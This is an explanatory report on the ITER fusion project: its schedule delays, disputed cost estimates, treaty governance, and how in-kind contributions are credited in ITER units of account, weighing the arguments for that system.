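# ITER's in-kind contributions and the failures of its intergovernmental management

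## ITER, its seven members and its missed dates

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France, next to the Cadarache nuclear research center. Seven members are building it: China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Each contributes most of its share as finished parts made by its own companies at home, and only a little in cash. When the seven signed their treaty in 2006, they expected the reactor to start operating in 2016. The present target is 2035. People who have studied the project disagree about how much of the delay comes from the way the members divided the work and the authority over it. The answer matters for any research program that several governments might run together, including an international consortium for AI safety research.

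### What the machine is for

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. ITER will fuse two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, at about 150 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons, and no solid wall could hold it. ITER is a tokamak, a machine that uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma inside a ring-shaped chamber. The plasma's particles are electrically charged, so the fields can steer them around the ring and away from its walls. Each fusion produces a helium nucleus and a neutron. The neutron has no charge, so it flies out of the plasma. The helium nucleus stays inside and heats the plasma further.

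ITER's *FAQs* give its goal as 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating power, for 400 to 600 seconds at a time. Physicists call the ratio of the two Q, so ITER is aiming for a Q of 10. The highest Q in any earlier tokamak was 0.67, at the European machine JET in the 1990s. At a Q of 10 the plasma would largely heat itself, because the helium nuclei would carry a fifth of the fusion power, or 100 megawatts, twice the external heating. Q leaves out the electricity used by the magnets, the cooling plant and the rest of the site, and ITER will not generate any electricity. Its members want the physics and the engineering experience for the power plants that might follow.

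A few large parts matter for what went wrong later. The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the plasma, has an interior of 1,400 cubic meters and is the first safety barrier against a release of radioactive material (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026). It comes in nine sectors of about 440 tonnes each, which workers will weld into a ring on site. The magnets around the vessel are superconducting and work only at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. In *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*, Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's Director-General since 2022, lists 18 D-shaped coils of some 300 tonnes each, six ring-shaped coils up to 24 meters across, and a central stack about 13 meters high. The thermal shields, panels with helium cooling pipes, sit between the vessel and the magnets and keep heat from reaching the coils.

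Each sector module consists of one vessel sector, its thermal shield and two of the D-shaped coils, and nine modules form the ring. A module's parts come from different members and have to fit one another within small tolerances. They also have to fit the buildings, nearly all of which Europe supplies. By July 2026 six of the nine modules were in place, and in October World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported that the last of Europe's sectors had reached the site.

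### The site, the treaty and the members

The project goes back to a 1985 summit at which Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan endorsed joint work on fusion. The Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and Europe began the design. China, South Korea and India joined between 2003 and 2005, while the members were arguing over the two remaining candidate sites. China, Russia and the European Union backed Cadarache, while the United States and South Korea backed Japan's site at Rokkasho.

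Cadarache, in France, won the contest to host ITER in June 2005, and Japan received compensation. Europe agreed that Japan would supply a fifth of the research staff and that 8% of the construction budget would go to partner facilities in Japan. Japan also got the right to name the first Director-General, and the members later extended that right to a second appointment, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). Japan's two appointees were Kaname Ikeda, who led the project from November 2005 until July 2010, and Osamu Motojima, who then held the post until 2015.

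The seven members signed the treaty in Paris in November 2006, for an initial term of 35 years. It came into force in October 2007 (European Commission, 2010). The treaty created the ITER Organization, the central body in France that is responsible for designing, licensing, assembling and operating the machine. Each member also set up a domestic agency, such as Europe's Fusion for Energy, to procure its share of the parts. According to ITER, each agency has its own staff and budget and signs its own contracts with industry.

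The ITER Council is made up of representatives of the seven members and meets at least twice a year. According to ITER's *Governance*, the Council appoints the Director-General and senior staff, approves the annual budget and decides the total budget. Every two years it also appoints an outside assessor to examine how well the ITER Organization manages its work. The Council has authority over the ITER Organization, but the domestic agencies answer to their own governments.

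Europe, as host, contributes five-elevenths (about 45.5%) of the construction cost, and the other six members contribute one-eleventh (about 9.1%) each. Members provide about nine-tenths of this in kind, as components, systems or buildings, and earn credit for it in a special accounting unit. Europe's share of the operating costs is 34%, while Japan and the United States each have a 13% share and the other four members 10% each.

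### The dates

When the treaty was signed, the European Union's research news service, CORDIS, published the first start date and cost estimate in *ITER parties sign agreement*: operation would begin in 2016, and construction would cost €5 billion over ten years. The estimate came from the 2001 design. Some accounts give €10 billion because they include another €5 billion for running the machine, as Agence Europe's *ITER to start work in 2018 most likely with increased budget* shows. ITER later said the construction estimate left out some labor costs, inflation and any allowance for the unexpected, and underestimated the time that assembly and commissioning would take.

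ITER reported that in June 2009 the Council accepted a new target "as a working basis", with first plasma by the end of 2018 and operation with deuterium and tritium in 2026. First plasma is the first time the machine produces any plasma, and for years its date served as the date of first operation. That November the Council asked for two dates, an early one that assumed current efforts to reduce risk would succeed and a late one that took every risk into account (ITER, 2009). These were November 2019 and July 2021. When the Council approved the project's first full baseline in July 2010, the official schedule used the optimistic end of this range. ITER announced only the early date, with deuterium-tritium operation to follow in March 2027 (ITER, 2010).

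The 2010 baseline capped costs at 4,700 kIUA (one kIUA is a thousand of the accounting units in which members earn credit). *Money talks* (Dulon, 2011) converts this to €7.3 billion at 2010 rates, but *ITER Council Approves New Project Baseline; Names New Director* (2010) puts the cost of the same baseline at about €15 billion.

Sources disagree about which date was in force over the next four years. Physics Today wrote in 2014 that the 2019 date had been set in 2008, but the Council's own announcements show that in June 2009 it was still working toward the end of 2018. The 2019 date was set in July 2010, and Nuclear Engineering International's *ITER remains on track* shows the Council standing by it in November 2011. By about the start of 2013, however, Nuclear Engineering International was giving the date as November 2020 and attributing the extra year to the earthquake of March 2011, which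 had damaged factories and test facilities in Japan. Most likely, 2019 remained the baseline date and 2020 became the working target. In June 2014, Physics Today found wide agreement that 2023 was more realistic than either.

The ITER Council did not endorse a new schedule until 2016. In June it endorsed December 2025 as the date for first plasma, according to ITER (2016), and in November it endorsed 2035 for deuterium-tritium operation, although ITER (2016) noted that each government still had to get the cost through its own budget process. That schedule also failed. The current schedule, which ITER (2024) presented in July 2024, plans for deuterium plasmas in 2035, full magnetic energy in 2036 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039. Barabaschi expects the machine to reach a Q of 10 in 2044. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put the cost of Europe's contribution alone at €25.8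 billion, a rise of €4.2 billion, according to Feore (2026) in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*. When the Council met in June 2026, ITER (2026) said the project was still following the 2024 plan.

| Plan | First operation | Deuterium-tritium operation | Cost figure of the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2006, treaty signing | 2016 | no date | €5 billion to build | CORDIS |
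| June 2009, working basis | First plasma, end of 2018 | 2026 | none adopted | ITER |
| July 2010, baseline | First plasma, November 2019 | March 2027 | 4,700 kIUA (€7.3 billion at 2010 rates) | ITER; Dulon |
| About early 2013, working target | First plasma, November 2020 | about 2027 | no new figure | Nuclear Engineering International |
| June and November 2016, baseline | First plasma, December 2025 | 2035 | €4 billion more than before | ITER; ITER |
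| July 2024, baseline | Deuterium plasmas, 2035 | 2039 | Europe's part alone: €25.8 billion | ITER; Feore |

ITER's planned start of operation was about ten years away in 2006, a little over nine in July 2010, nine and a half in June 2016 and about eleven in 2024. The 2024 date refers to a different event from the earlier ones. The 2016 plan called for a brief, low-energy first plasma in a partly built machine, followed by years of further assembly, while the 2024 plan starts research later with a more complete machine.

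The planned start of deuterium-tritium operation is the fairer measure of delay because its meaning has stayed roughly the same. Between July 2010 and November 2016, that date moved back by about eight years, more than a year for every year that passed. Between 2016 and 2024, it moved back by four years in a little under eight. This may be an improvement, but a delay enters the official schedule only when somebody admits it, and part of the delay that the Council recorded in 2016 arose because the 2010 schedule was too optimistic.

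### Why nobody knows the total cost

The two cost figures for the 2010 baseline, €7.3 billion and €15 billion, differ by a factor of two, though both are reported correctly. To share the work fairly, ITER's accounting unit gives each component an agreed value, so that a magnet made in Japan and one made in Europe can earn comparable credit. It does not record what the members paid. Each member pays its own manufacturers, in its own currency and at local prices, and does not report the bill to the ITER Organization, as a US Department of Energy spokesperson told Physics Today (*ITER disputes DOE's cost estimate of fusion project*, 2018). The ITER Organization can therefore total its own spending and the credit it has promised, but not what the members have spent.

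In July 2013, Physics Today's *Cost increases at fusion project going critical* (2013) observed that apparently no one really knew what ITER would cost. Four US senators had already ordered an investigation.

Estimating ITER's total cost requires scaling up one member's estimate according to that member's share, and the result depends heavily on the member chosen. In a draft prepared for Congress, the ITER Organization started from Europe's costs and estimated €18 to 22 billion up to first plasma. Starting from the US estimate gave €44 billion, according to Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats*. The ITER Organization's draft described the higher figure as "highly inaccurate," partly because contracts cost much more in the United States.

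The dispute over cost resumed in 2018, when the US Department of Energy told the Senate that construction would cost $65 billion and Bernard Bigot, then ITER's Director-General, stood by $22 billion. The department had extrapolated from the highest estimate of the US share, and it adds nearly 50% for contingencies, while South Korea, China and Japan add nothing. In 2014, estimates of the US share alone ranged from $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion, mostly because they included different contingencies.

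Europe's figures at the time, with a 10% contingency, implied a total of about €25.6 billion. Bigot argued that the real total would be lower, because costs in India, China, South Korea and Russia were 15 to 20% below European ones. But those four members are responsible for only 36% of the project, so their lower costs reduce the total by only about 6%, to about €24 billion. That was about $30 billion at the exchange rate of the time, which matches neither side's figure.

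ITER's cost in euros also depends on which year's conversion rate is used. The 2010 ceiling of 4,700 kIUA was worth €7.3 billion at the 2010 rate and would be worth about €10 billion at the 2025 rate for the same parts.

Europe's own contribution is the closest thing to a consistent cost record. In 2001 planners expected Europe to pay €2.7 billion toward construction, and in 2010 European governments capped the figure at €6.6 billion, according to Research Professional News' *Iter to cost Europe 10bn* (2017). Agence Europe's *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns* reports that Fusion for Energy later recalculated it at €12 billion in 2008 prices, before contingencies. The auditors' €25.8 billion may include inflation and spending that the earlier figures left out, so it does not establish that Europe's costs have grown almost tenfold. The rise from €2.7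 billion to €6.6 billion, however, came before assembly of the reactor had begun.

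## How a contribution in kind works

A member is credited with the agreed value of the parts it supplies to ITER, whatever it spends on them, so the rise in Europe's costs did not in itself increase Europe's contribution. The rules are in the treaty, the understandings that the negotiators completed in April 2006, and the agreements that the ITER Organization signs with the domestic agencies for particular components.

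### Money and authority in the treaty

The ITER treaty, formally the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), lets members contribute in kind or in cash (Article 8). Contributions in kind include components, equipment, materials, services, and staff on loan to the ITER Organization. Each member makes these contributions through its domestic agency but may pay cash directly. Separate documents set each member's share, and only a unanimous Council decision can change them.

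The usual figure of nine-tenths in kind refers to ITER's components, as in Loarte (2026), in *WAAS Talks on Science for Human Security*. The ITER Organization also needs cash for its staff, much of the assembly work and the parts it buys itself. Members contributed €386 million in cash and €216 million in kind in 2024, according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025). By the end of that year, they had paid in €5.35 billion since the project began and had earned 1,807 kIUA of credit for work in kind, according to the organization's annual report. At the 2024 rate, the credit was worth about €3.8 billion.

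Under Article 7, the Director-General appoints and directs the staff, obtains the nuclear license and is responsible for safety. The Director-General must also "ensure the quality and fitness of components and systems" for ITER and accept finished work. But the article gives the Director-General no power over a domestic agency's budget, staff or contracts.

The negotiators' understandings, reproduced in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), gave the ITER Organization final responsibility for quality throughout the project and promised it the means to exercise that responsibility: setting specifications and delivery dates, taking part in choosing suppliers, monitoring their progress and verifying the results. Draft regulations of the same date limited the organization's freedom even with its own cash, requiring the Council's approval for any contract above €500,000,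 or above €100,000 if the organization had not held a full competitive tender.

The Council holds the larger powers. Under Article 6, all seven members must agree on:

- the appointment, replacement or extension of the Director-General
- the staff regulations and the regulations for managing resources
- the main management structure and the size of the staff
- the total budget for each phase, the range within which it may vary, and the initial project plan
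- any change to how the members share the cost
- cooperation agreements with outside bodies, and the admission of new members
- amendments to recommend to the members' governments
- loans, guarantees and security
- export-control proposals and the policy on peaceful uses
- compensation for damage that the ITER Organization causes
- waivers of immunity, and any further powers the Council needs
- the Council's own rules of procedure and its voting system

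The members must use their best efforts to reach consensus on everything else, and if they fail, the Council takes a weighted vote. These matters include the annual budget, yearly updates to the project plan, senior appointments, technical design changes and the choice of the outside management assessor. Moving a package of work from one member to another also requires the consent of both, and Europe, as host, must agree to any decision on safety or licensing.

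A majority can approve next year's spending as long as it stays within the agreed total budget. If a delay pushes the total beyond its permitted range, all seven governments must approve the increase.

The draft rules of procedure from April 2006 gave Europe three votes during construction and each of the other six members one. A proposal needed six of the nine votes to pass, so Europe could block one with the support of any other member but not alone, and blocking one without Europe would take four members. For the operating phase, the draft gave Europe six of twenty votes, Japan and the United States three each, and the other four members two each. A proposal would then need eleven votes from at least four members.

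There seems to be no public record of the Council ever taking a weighted vote. That is only weak evidence that it never has, because the Council meets in private and decides what to announce. But the members clearly expected to work by consensus.

### Disputes, withdrawal and amendment

A Director-General or member who believes that another member has failed to do its part has little recourse under the treaty. Article 25, in the text attached to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), requires the parties to a dispute to consult. If that fails, either can ask the Council's chair to mediate, and the mediation must finish within 60 days of its first meeting. After that the parties "may agree" to another procedure, such as arbitration, but neither can force the other into it. The treaty also has no procedure for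 expelling a member or suspending its vote.

A member that leaves ITER still owes its full contribution to construction. If it leaves once ITER is operating, it also owes its share of the cost of dismantling the machine. Members could give notice only after the treaty had been in force for ten years, in October 2017. Europe, as host, cannot leave. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the notice, so a member that gave notice in 2027 would leave at the end of 2028.

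Any member can propose an amendment, but the Council must recommend it unanimously and then every member must ratify it at home. Each government therefore has two chances to stop a change, and the second may depend on its parliament.

The members will soon need to agree unanimously to extend the ITER treaty, whose initial term ends in October 2042. Article 24 reserves the last five years for shutting the machine down, unless France agrees to a shorter period. Under the 2024 schedule, deuterium-tritium operation starts in 2039, two years after the shutdown phase should have begun, and the machine reaches its main goal in 2044. The Council can extend the term by up to ten years without amending the treaty, but it must decide at least six years before the term expires, by October 2036.

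### From allocation to acceptance

India's cold boxes, insulated vessels that distribute cold helium from ITER's refrigeration plant, have gone through most of the steps that lead from the treaty to a working part.

The negotiators began by allocating the work among the members. Using estimates from the 2001 design, they valued the construction of ITER at 3,577.7 kIUA. Components, buildings and assembly made up 3,020.7 kIUA of this, and management and research made up the rest. Europe's share came to 1,626 kIUA and each of the other members' to 325. The members could add a tenth to the total, but only if all agreed. The negotiators divided the work into about 90 packages and assigned these according to what each member could make and wanted to make. India, for example, took all of the helium distribution equipment, valued at 16.2 kIUA.

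Japan received about twice as much work as any other member except Europe. As part of the agreement on the site, Europe passed work worth about a tenth of the construction cost to Japanese suppliers, and pays for it in cash.

A member takes on its first risk at this stage, because the treaty provides no automatic remedy if a package costs far more than its agreed value.

The ITER Organization and the domestic agency then sign a procurement arrangement, which authorizes the agency to begin. It contains the technical specifications, quality requirements, milestones, the credit for each milestone and the procedure for making changes. Some arrangements give the agency a detailed design to build. Others give it a functional specification, which defines what the part must do and leaves the design to the agency and its supplier. The ITER Organization's *Sharing the ITER pie* explains that an agency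 may therefore start with engineering design, tests and prototypes before manufacturing. In principle, the ITER Organization is responsible for correcting mistakes in a detailed design, while an agency working from a functional specification bears more of the risk that the design will take too long or cost too much.

Negotiating an arrangement takes months. The ITER Organization once planned about 140 of them, and by the end of 2024 the seven agencies had signed 121. Europe, Japan and South Korea still had some to sign.

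The agency then holds a tender under its own rules and signs a contract with a manufacturer. The ITER Organization helps identify possible suppliers, judge their technical proposals and choose among them, but it is not a party to the contract. If the price rises or the supplier fails, the agency, and therefore the member's government, bears the loss. The agency can pass some of the risk to the manufacturer. According to Fusion for Energy's *Final Accounts 2025* (2026), Europe's agency held performance guarantees worth €111 million from its suppliers at the end of 2025, which is small compared with the €650 million it spent on operations that year.

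During manufacture, the agency must ensure that its supplier meets the ITER Organization's quality requirements. The ITER Organization monitors the work, and the treaty provides for a field team in each member's territory to do this. A part must pass acceptance tests before it leaves the factory. In 2024, India's last two cold boxes passed their tests and left for France, where the first three were already in position in the reactor building.

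European manufacturers usually deliver straight to the ITER Organization, which decides whether to accept the part and then informs the agency. For parts from outside Europe, Fusion for Energy pays for transport to the site from the port at Fos-sur-Mer or the airport at Marignane. Under the draft regulations of 2006, ownership normally passes to the ITER Organization on acceptance. Until then, the agency supplying the part is mainly responsible for defects. The ITER Organization can also accept a part with reservations, which leaves some questions open after the transfer.

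Each important milestone in an arrangement carries an amount of credit, which the ITER Organization releases after checking the documents that prove the milestone complete. By the end of 2024, India had received 53.4% of the credit for its helium distribution equipment. Delivery alone does not always earn full credit. China had delivered all of the magnet supports by then but had received 57.1% of the credit for them, presumably because later milestones were still open.

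This gives the ITER Organization less leverage over its suppliers than an ordinary customer has. Ina Backbier, a senior project coordinator there, described its relations with the agencies as a partnership "without a typical client/supplier relationship." An ordinary customer can refuse to pay a manufacturer that falls behind, but the ITER Organization cannot, because the agency pays the manufacturer. It can refuse to release credit, which leaves the member with an unfulfilled obligation.

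The negotiators planned for the possibility that an agency could not deliver. The agency and the Director-General would first try to agree on a recovery plan. If they failed, the agency would have to give the ITER Organization enough money to buy the part and administer the purchase. An agency could also choose to hand over technical control, or the whole purchase, from the start.

The members have used this flexibility on the vacuum vessel. The 2006 allocation gave Europe 80% of the main vessel and South Korea 20%. In the end South Korea made four of the nine sectors, two under its own procurement arrangement and two under a direct contract with the ITER Organization.

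### What the unit of account measures

One ITER unit of account is worth $1,000 at January 1989 prices, so one kIUA is worth a million 1989 dollars. The Director-General revises the conversion into euros each year using a European consumer price index. The rate was €1,975.41 in 2023 and €2,082.08 in 2024, a rise of 5.4%. The ITER Organization uses the rate to value cash contributions and to enter finished components in its accounts.

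The members separated credit from cost because crediting money spent would have let a member with high wages or a badly run agency complete its share of ITER with less hardware than the others. Since the credit for each contribution is fixed, a member keeps any savings and bears any losses from building it.

A contribution can cost a member far more than the credit it earns. Under the 2010 ceiling of 4,700 kIUA, Europe's share is about 2,137 kIUA, or €4.4 billion at the 2024 rate. Fusion for Energy now expects Europe's part of construction to cost €23.3 billion in 2025 prices, about five times as much. The comparison is rough, since the higher figure includes the agency's running costs, an allowance for risks and work that members added after 2010. But those additions are unlikely to explain most of the difference. Either the original values were too low, or European manufacturing was much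 more expensive than the negotiators assumed, or both.

A member pays for any cost overrun on the components it supplies and keeps any savings. Suppose its agency agrees to supply a component for a credit of 50 kIUA, worth about €104 million at the 2024 rate, and expects the component to cost €80 million. If manufacturing difficulties raise the cost to €120 million, the agency pays the extra €40 million from its own government's money and still receives 50 kIUA. The ITER Organization and the other six members pay none of the extra cost. If the component costs only €60 million, the member saves €20 million and receives the same 50 kIUA.

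The outcome is different if the ITER Organization caused some of the increase. Suppose €15 million of the €40 million came from a change the Organization requested after the agency had signed the contract. The 2006 negotiators expected to record the effect of each such change in units of account and balance the total within each member's share, or compensate the member in some other way. Under their draft regulations, a member with a large extra cost could ask the Council for a remedy, but had to prove the cost and show that it could not absorb it.

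Since then, the ITER Organization has acquired a reserve fund that can pay cash for changes it requests. For Europe, the fund covers changes requested after 5 March 2015. Fusion for Energy can count the money as revenue only after a project board has authorized the payment, the Director-General has approved the change to the contract, and the supplier has done the work. In the example, the fund would pay €15 million and the member €105 million. The fund's money comes from the ITER Organization's budget, so all seven members share that part of the cost.

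The credit for a component can also change. Every year the ITER Organization adjusts the value of the members' packages for refinements to procurement arrangements and for "additional direct investment," extra work that results from requests to change the project. If it raised the credit for the hypothetical component from 50 to 55 kIUA, the member would be credited with more of its share of ITER, but its agency would have no more cash to pay the manufacturer.

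| Invented case | Final cost | Credit | Member pays | Reserve fund pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | €80 million | 50 kIUA | €80 million | nothing |
| The manufacturer has difficulties | €120 million | 50 kIUA | €120 million | nothing |
| €15 million of the increase comes from a requested change, paid in cash | €120 million | 50 kIUA | €105 million | €15 million |
| The same change earns credit and no cash | €120 million | 55 kIUA | €120 million | nothing |

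If the member passed the work to the ITER Organization, it would still have to cover the full estimated cost. If the estimate were €120 million, the member would owe €104 million, the value of the credit, plus about €16 million. The ITER Organization's accounts record such extra payments under a separate heading, "additional cash compensation."

The reserve fund has paid for only a small part of Europe's work. Fusion for Energy recorded €5.8 million of revenue from it in 2025, less than 1% of its operational spending. The agency says changes in requirements were "a major problem" in earlier years and doubts they can be eliminated. Members have also settled some differences between themselves. In January 2014, after Japan asked for more money, Europe agreed to pay it a further €75 million for the work Europe had transferred to it. Europe paid most of this in 2020 and expects to pay the rest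 by the end of 2026.

### How the members divided the magnets

The magnets accounted for about a quarter of the value of ITER's components and buildings in 2006, and all seven members except India make parts of them. The table gives the allocation that the negotiators agreed on. The conductor is the superconducting cable that manufacturers wind into coils.

| Part of the magnet system | Value in 2006 | Who makes it |
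|---|---|---|
| Conductor for the D-shaped (toroidal field) coils | 215 kIUA | Japan 25%, Europe 20%, Russia 20%, South Korea 20%, United States 8%, China 7% |
| Winding of the toroidal field coils | 167.5 kIUA | Europe (10 coils), Japan (9 coils) |
| Steel structures for the toroidal field coils | 99.1 kIUA | Japan, with final assembly of 10 coil cases in Europe |
| Conductor for the ring-shaped (poloidal field) coils | 74.3 kIUA | China 69%, Russia 18%, Europe 13% |
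| Poloidal field coils | 47.2 kIUA | Europe (5 coils), Russia (1 coil) |
| Conductor for the central stack | 90 kIUA | Japan |
| Central stack | 39.6 kIUA | United States |
| Supports, correction coils and feeders | 51.6 kIUA | China |

Several ITER members help make and install each toroidal field coil. Six domestic agencies supplied conductor to two winding lines, one set up by Europe and the other by Japan. Japan made the steel cases for both lines, so the cases for the European coils had to be shipped to Europe. The finished coils went to France, where workers use South Korean tools to join them to South Korean thermal shields and to vessel sectors from Europe or South Korea. The vessel sectors contain shielding blocks from India.

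Lengths of conductor from six countries had to be interchangeable in the winding machines, and a case made in Japan had to fit a coil wound in Europe. Each procurement arrangement was between one agency and the ITER Organization. A coil manufacturer waiting for conductor from another member could complain to the ITER Organization, which had an agreement with every agency involved but did not pay any of the manufacturers.

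By the end of 2024 the members had delivered all of the toroidal field conductor and all 19 coils, one more than the machine needs. A component divided among six suppliers could therefore still be built, but the deliveries alone don't show how much time or expense the division added.

The allocation of packages departed from the negotiators' own guideline that the ITER Organization should buy any package whose design needed close integration. The negotiators reserved packages worth about 11% of the total value for the organization, including the control system, much of the equipment for maintaining radioactive parts, and a large share of the assembly work. They reserved almost nothing from the magnets, where members wanted manufacturing experience for their own industries.

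## The case for in-kind contributions

ITER's founders considered and rejected a more centralized way of building the machine. In 1989 the council in charge of the early design work asked a working group how to organize the engineering phase. Europe had built JET with a central team that put contracts out to open tender, and thought this more efficient. According to *The ways and means of ITER* (Åberg, 2021), other parties apparently found competitive tendering hard to understand and wanted less cash to cross borders. The working group proposed a compromise in which the project's director would divide the work into packages and each party would carry out its own. The 2006 treaty kept much of this arrangement.

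G. S. Lee, then a deputy director-general of ITER, told Åberg that ITER could be built only with in-kind contributions, and that not building it would be worse. ITER's managers do not defend the system as good engineering. Four arguments support Lee's view: members join to learn how to build fusion machines, parliaments pay more readily for work at home, agreeing on a value for each contribution avoids disputes over currencies and wages, and a member with its own factories and half-built parts is less likely to leave.

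### Learning to build fusion machines

The learning argument assumes that members want their own fusion power plants, that they will need manufacturers who can build them, and that manufacturers learn how only by making the parts. If so, buying each part from the best supplier would leave most members paying to train another country's industry. According to the ITER Organization's *Manufacturing for ITER*, members share the work so that each gains direct industrial experience and prepares for the demonstration reactor that should follow ITER. For the same reason, several members often make the same component.

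The superconducting magnets are the best evidence for this argument. Before ITER, the world produced about 15 tonnes a year of niobium-tin strand, the fine wire in the cables of ITER's most powerful magnets. Nine suppliers working for six domestic agencies delivered almost 700 tonnes for ITER in about eight years, and output peaked at 100 tonnes a year, according to Barabaschi. Manufacturers finished the last magnets in 2025, about 17 years after work on the conductor began.

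Russia gained a plant at Glazov that can make 30 tonnes of superconductor a year, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. Russian state media describe a domestic superconductor industry as the country's greatest benefit from ITER, for example in Sputnik's *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026). In Europe, more than a third of the firms working on ITER developed new technologies as a result, according to the European Commission's *Mid-term progress report in accordance with Article 5b of the Council Decision* (2019).

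But an order for 700 tonnes of strand would have raised world output whoever placed it. In-kind supply determined where the new capacity went. A central buyer might have chosen two or three manufacturers, and most members would have gained no new capacity. Dividing the order among nine manufacturers gave each an average of less than 80 tonnes over eight years.

Each extra manufacturer needs its own tooling and trial production, and must pass qualification tests showing that its product meets the specification. For its toroidal field coils, Europe used three groups of companies, one for each phase of the work, while Japan used two suppliers that each managed the whole process. Two production lines can work in parallel, and a problem in one need not stop the other, so not all of the extra expense was waste. There seems to be no public estimate of how much a single line would have saved.

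Duplication can also affect safety. Akko Maas, a knowledge management officer at ITER, told Åberg that any engineer would advise against dividing a safety barrier among manufacturers, as ITER has done with the vacuum vessel.

Some members may learn little because their shares are too small. Four members are developing gyrotrons, the tubes that generate microwaves to heat the plasma. India will supply only two, and planned its final design review for 2026. When the 2024 schedule required up to 48 more, the ITER Organization turned to Japan and Russia, which had already delivered their first gyrotrons. India's engineers will learn to develop a gyrotron but will get little practice at producing them in series.

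In principle, members can make up for this by sharing what they learn. Robert Iotti, chair of the ITER Council, told Congress in 2014 that the United States was getting full access to the project's intellectual property for about 9% of the cost (*Testimony (Written Statement) of Robert C. Iotti*). But access to a design is less useful than experience of making the part, and the designs have been slow to reach companies outside the project. ITER's managers had expected to build the machine first and pass on the knowledge afterwards, according to Fusion Energy Insights' *3 Key Insights* (2026), but private fusion companies are now developing their own machines. Science|Business reported that some of these companies doubt they can learn much from ITER. Some researchers think private firms may reach key technical milestones before ITER does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*.

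Members wanted to make the magnets so that they could learn from the work, and the magnets are evidence that they did. Learning is a weaker reason for dividing every major system among several members.

### Spending at home

Governments that pay for a shared project often expect contracts worth about as much as their contribution, a principle known as fair return. In-kind supply largely guarantees this, because each member places its own contracts. The political argument is that legislators, who care about jobs and orders in their own country, will approve a larger or steadier contribution if most of the money stays there.

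About 80% of the US contribution pays for components made in the United States, according to Iotti, and the DOE Office of Science's *ITER* (2018) gives the same share for spending on design and fabrication. More than 800 companies in 46 states have worked on the US contribution, according to US ITER's *Industry Impact* (2026), which lists major contractors by town and state, making it easy for members of Congress to find those in the areas they represent.

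But even though the money was spent at home, Congress did not provide enough to keep the United States on schedule. In 2014 Iotti told Congress that US funding was clearly too low for the country to deliver all its parts by the dates the Council had approved. Congress might have paid even less toward a cash contribution, but nobody can know whether it would have.

Better evidence that governments care about fair return comes from Europe, where they also seek it from one another. The European Union chose Cadarache over a Spanish site, Vandellòs, as its proposed site for ITER, and compensated Spain by putting Fusion for Energy in Barcelona, hundreds of kilometers from the reactor. While he was ITER's Director-General, Bernard Bigot told Åberg that this was a trade-off, perhaps wrong on technical grounds but the only way to move the project forward. The European Parliament and the EU's member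 governments have also asked Fusion for Energy to address the uneven distribution of its contracts. French companies receive the most, though France also pays a fifth of Europe's contribution during construction.

Whether the spending makes a country richer is a different question, and the answer depends on what else the money could have bought. Consultants working for the European Commission estimated the effects of Europe's spending on ITER from 2008 to 2017 in two ways:

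| Europe's spending on ITER compared with | Gain in gross value added | Gain in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Not spending the money at all | almost €4.8 billion | 34,000 job-years |
| Spending the same money across the rest of the EU economy | €132 million | 5,800 job-years |

Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus what they buy from other firms. By this measure, spending the money on almost anything else in Europe would have produced about 97% of the apparent gain. The claim that ITER is unusually good for European industry therefore depends mostly on the consultants' forecast that spin-offs would add €2.2 billion and 10,900 jobs between 2018 and 2030.

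Neither comparison measures the advantage of contributing in kind rather than in cash. A central buyer would have spent some of Europe's cash in Europe and some in other members' factories. In-kind supply could account for much of the €4.8 billion, but it would account for very little if European firms had won nearly as much work from that buyer as they have now. The buildings would have gone up in France either way.

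The political argument can hold despite the small net gain, because it depends only on legislators valuing visible work in their own countries. They may value it even when other spending would create just as many jobs.

### Credit instead of cash

Members have different wages and prices, and their currencies rise and fall over the decades the project lasts. With a shared cash budget, any large change in these could start an argument about who should pay more. The working group therefore proposed valuing tasks in a unit that did not depend on exchange rates, wages or overheads, which became the ITER unit of account. Fusion for Energy's *What is the European contribution to ITER?* still presents independence from currency values as the advantage of contributing in kind.

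A country short of foreign currency benefits most from this, because it can pay its own engineers in its own money. Russia was in that position in the 1990s. A cash contribution fixed in dollars would have cost it more rubles each time the ruble fell, but the work required to earn a fixed number of credits stayed the same. Russia still had to pay its engineers, however, and Åberg found that it had trouble completing its tasks and supplying staff because its finances and research institutes were in poor condition.

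Members also argued about the credits. During the design phase, the national teams wanted more credit for building or upgrading test facilities, while the central team wanted to credit only the portion that ITER needed. The teams also had to keep renegotiating tasks that overlapped or left gaps. Such disputes continued during construction even though members had agreed on values, as when Japan asked for more money for work it had taken over from Europe.

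Agreed values are a sensible way to run an in-kind system, but on their own they are a weak reason to have one. Members could have avoided most currency disputes by fixing cash contributions in euros and leaving each government to bear its own exchange-rate risk. That would have been harder on the poorer members, but it would have left a clearer record of what ITER cost.

### Keeping members in

A member that has built factories and trained a workforce for ITER loses much of that investment if it leaves, and the other members lose a supplier they may not be able to replace. In-kind supply should therefore discourage members from withdrawing or trying to push another member out.

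The United States left ITER in 1998, during the design phase, before any member had built its share of the reactor. National finances and politics were decisive, according to Åberg, but the United States also had the least interest in this type of machine. In the early 1980s, tokamaks made up about 30% of its fusion program, compared with about 80% in Japan, Western Europe and the Soviet Union. It later rejoined, and no member has left since the construction treaty came into force. This fits the argument, but the treaty's withdrawal terms also discourage leaving, so the record does not show how much the factories helped keep members in.

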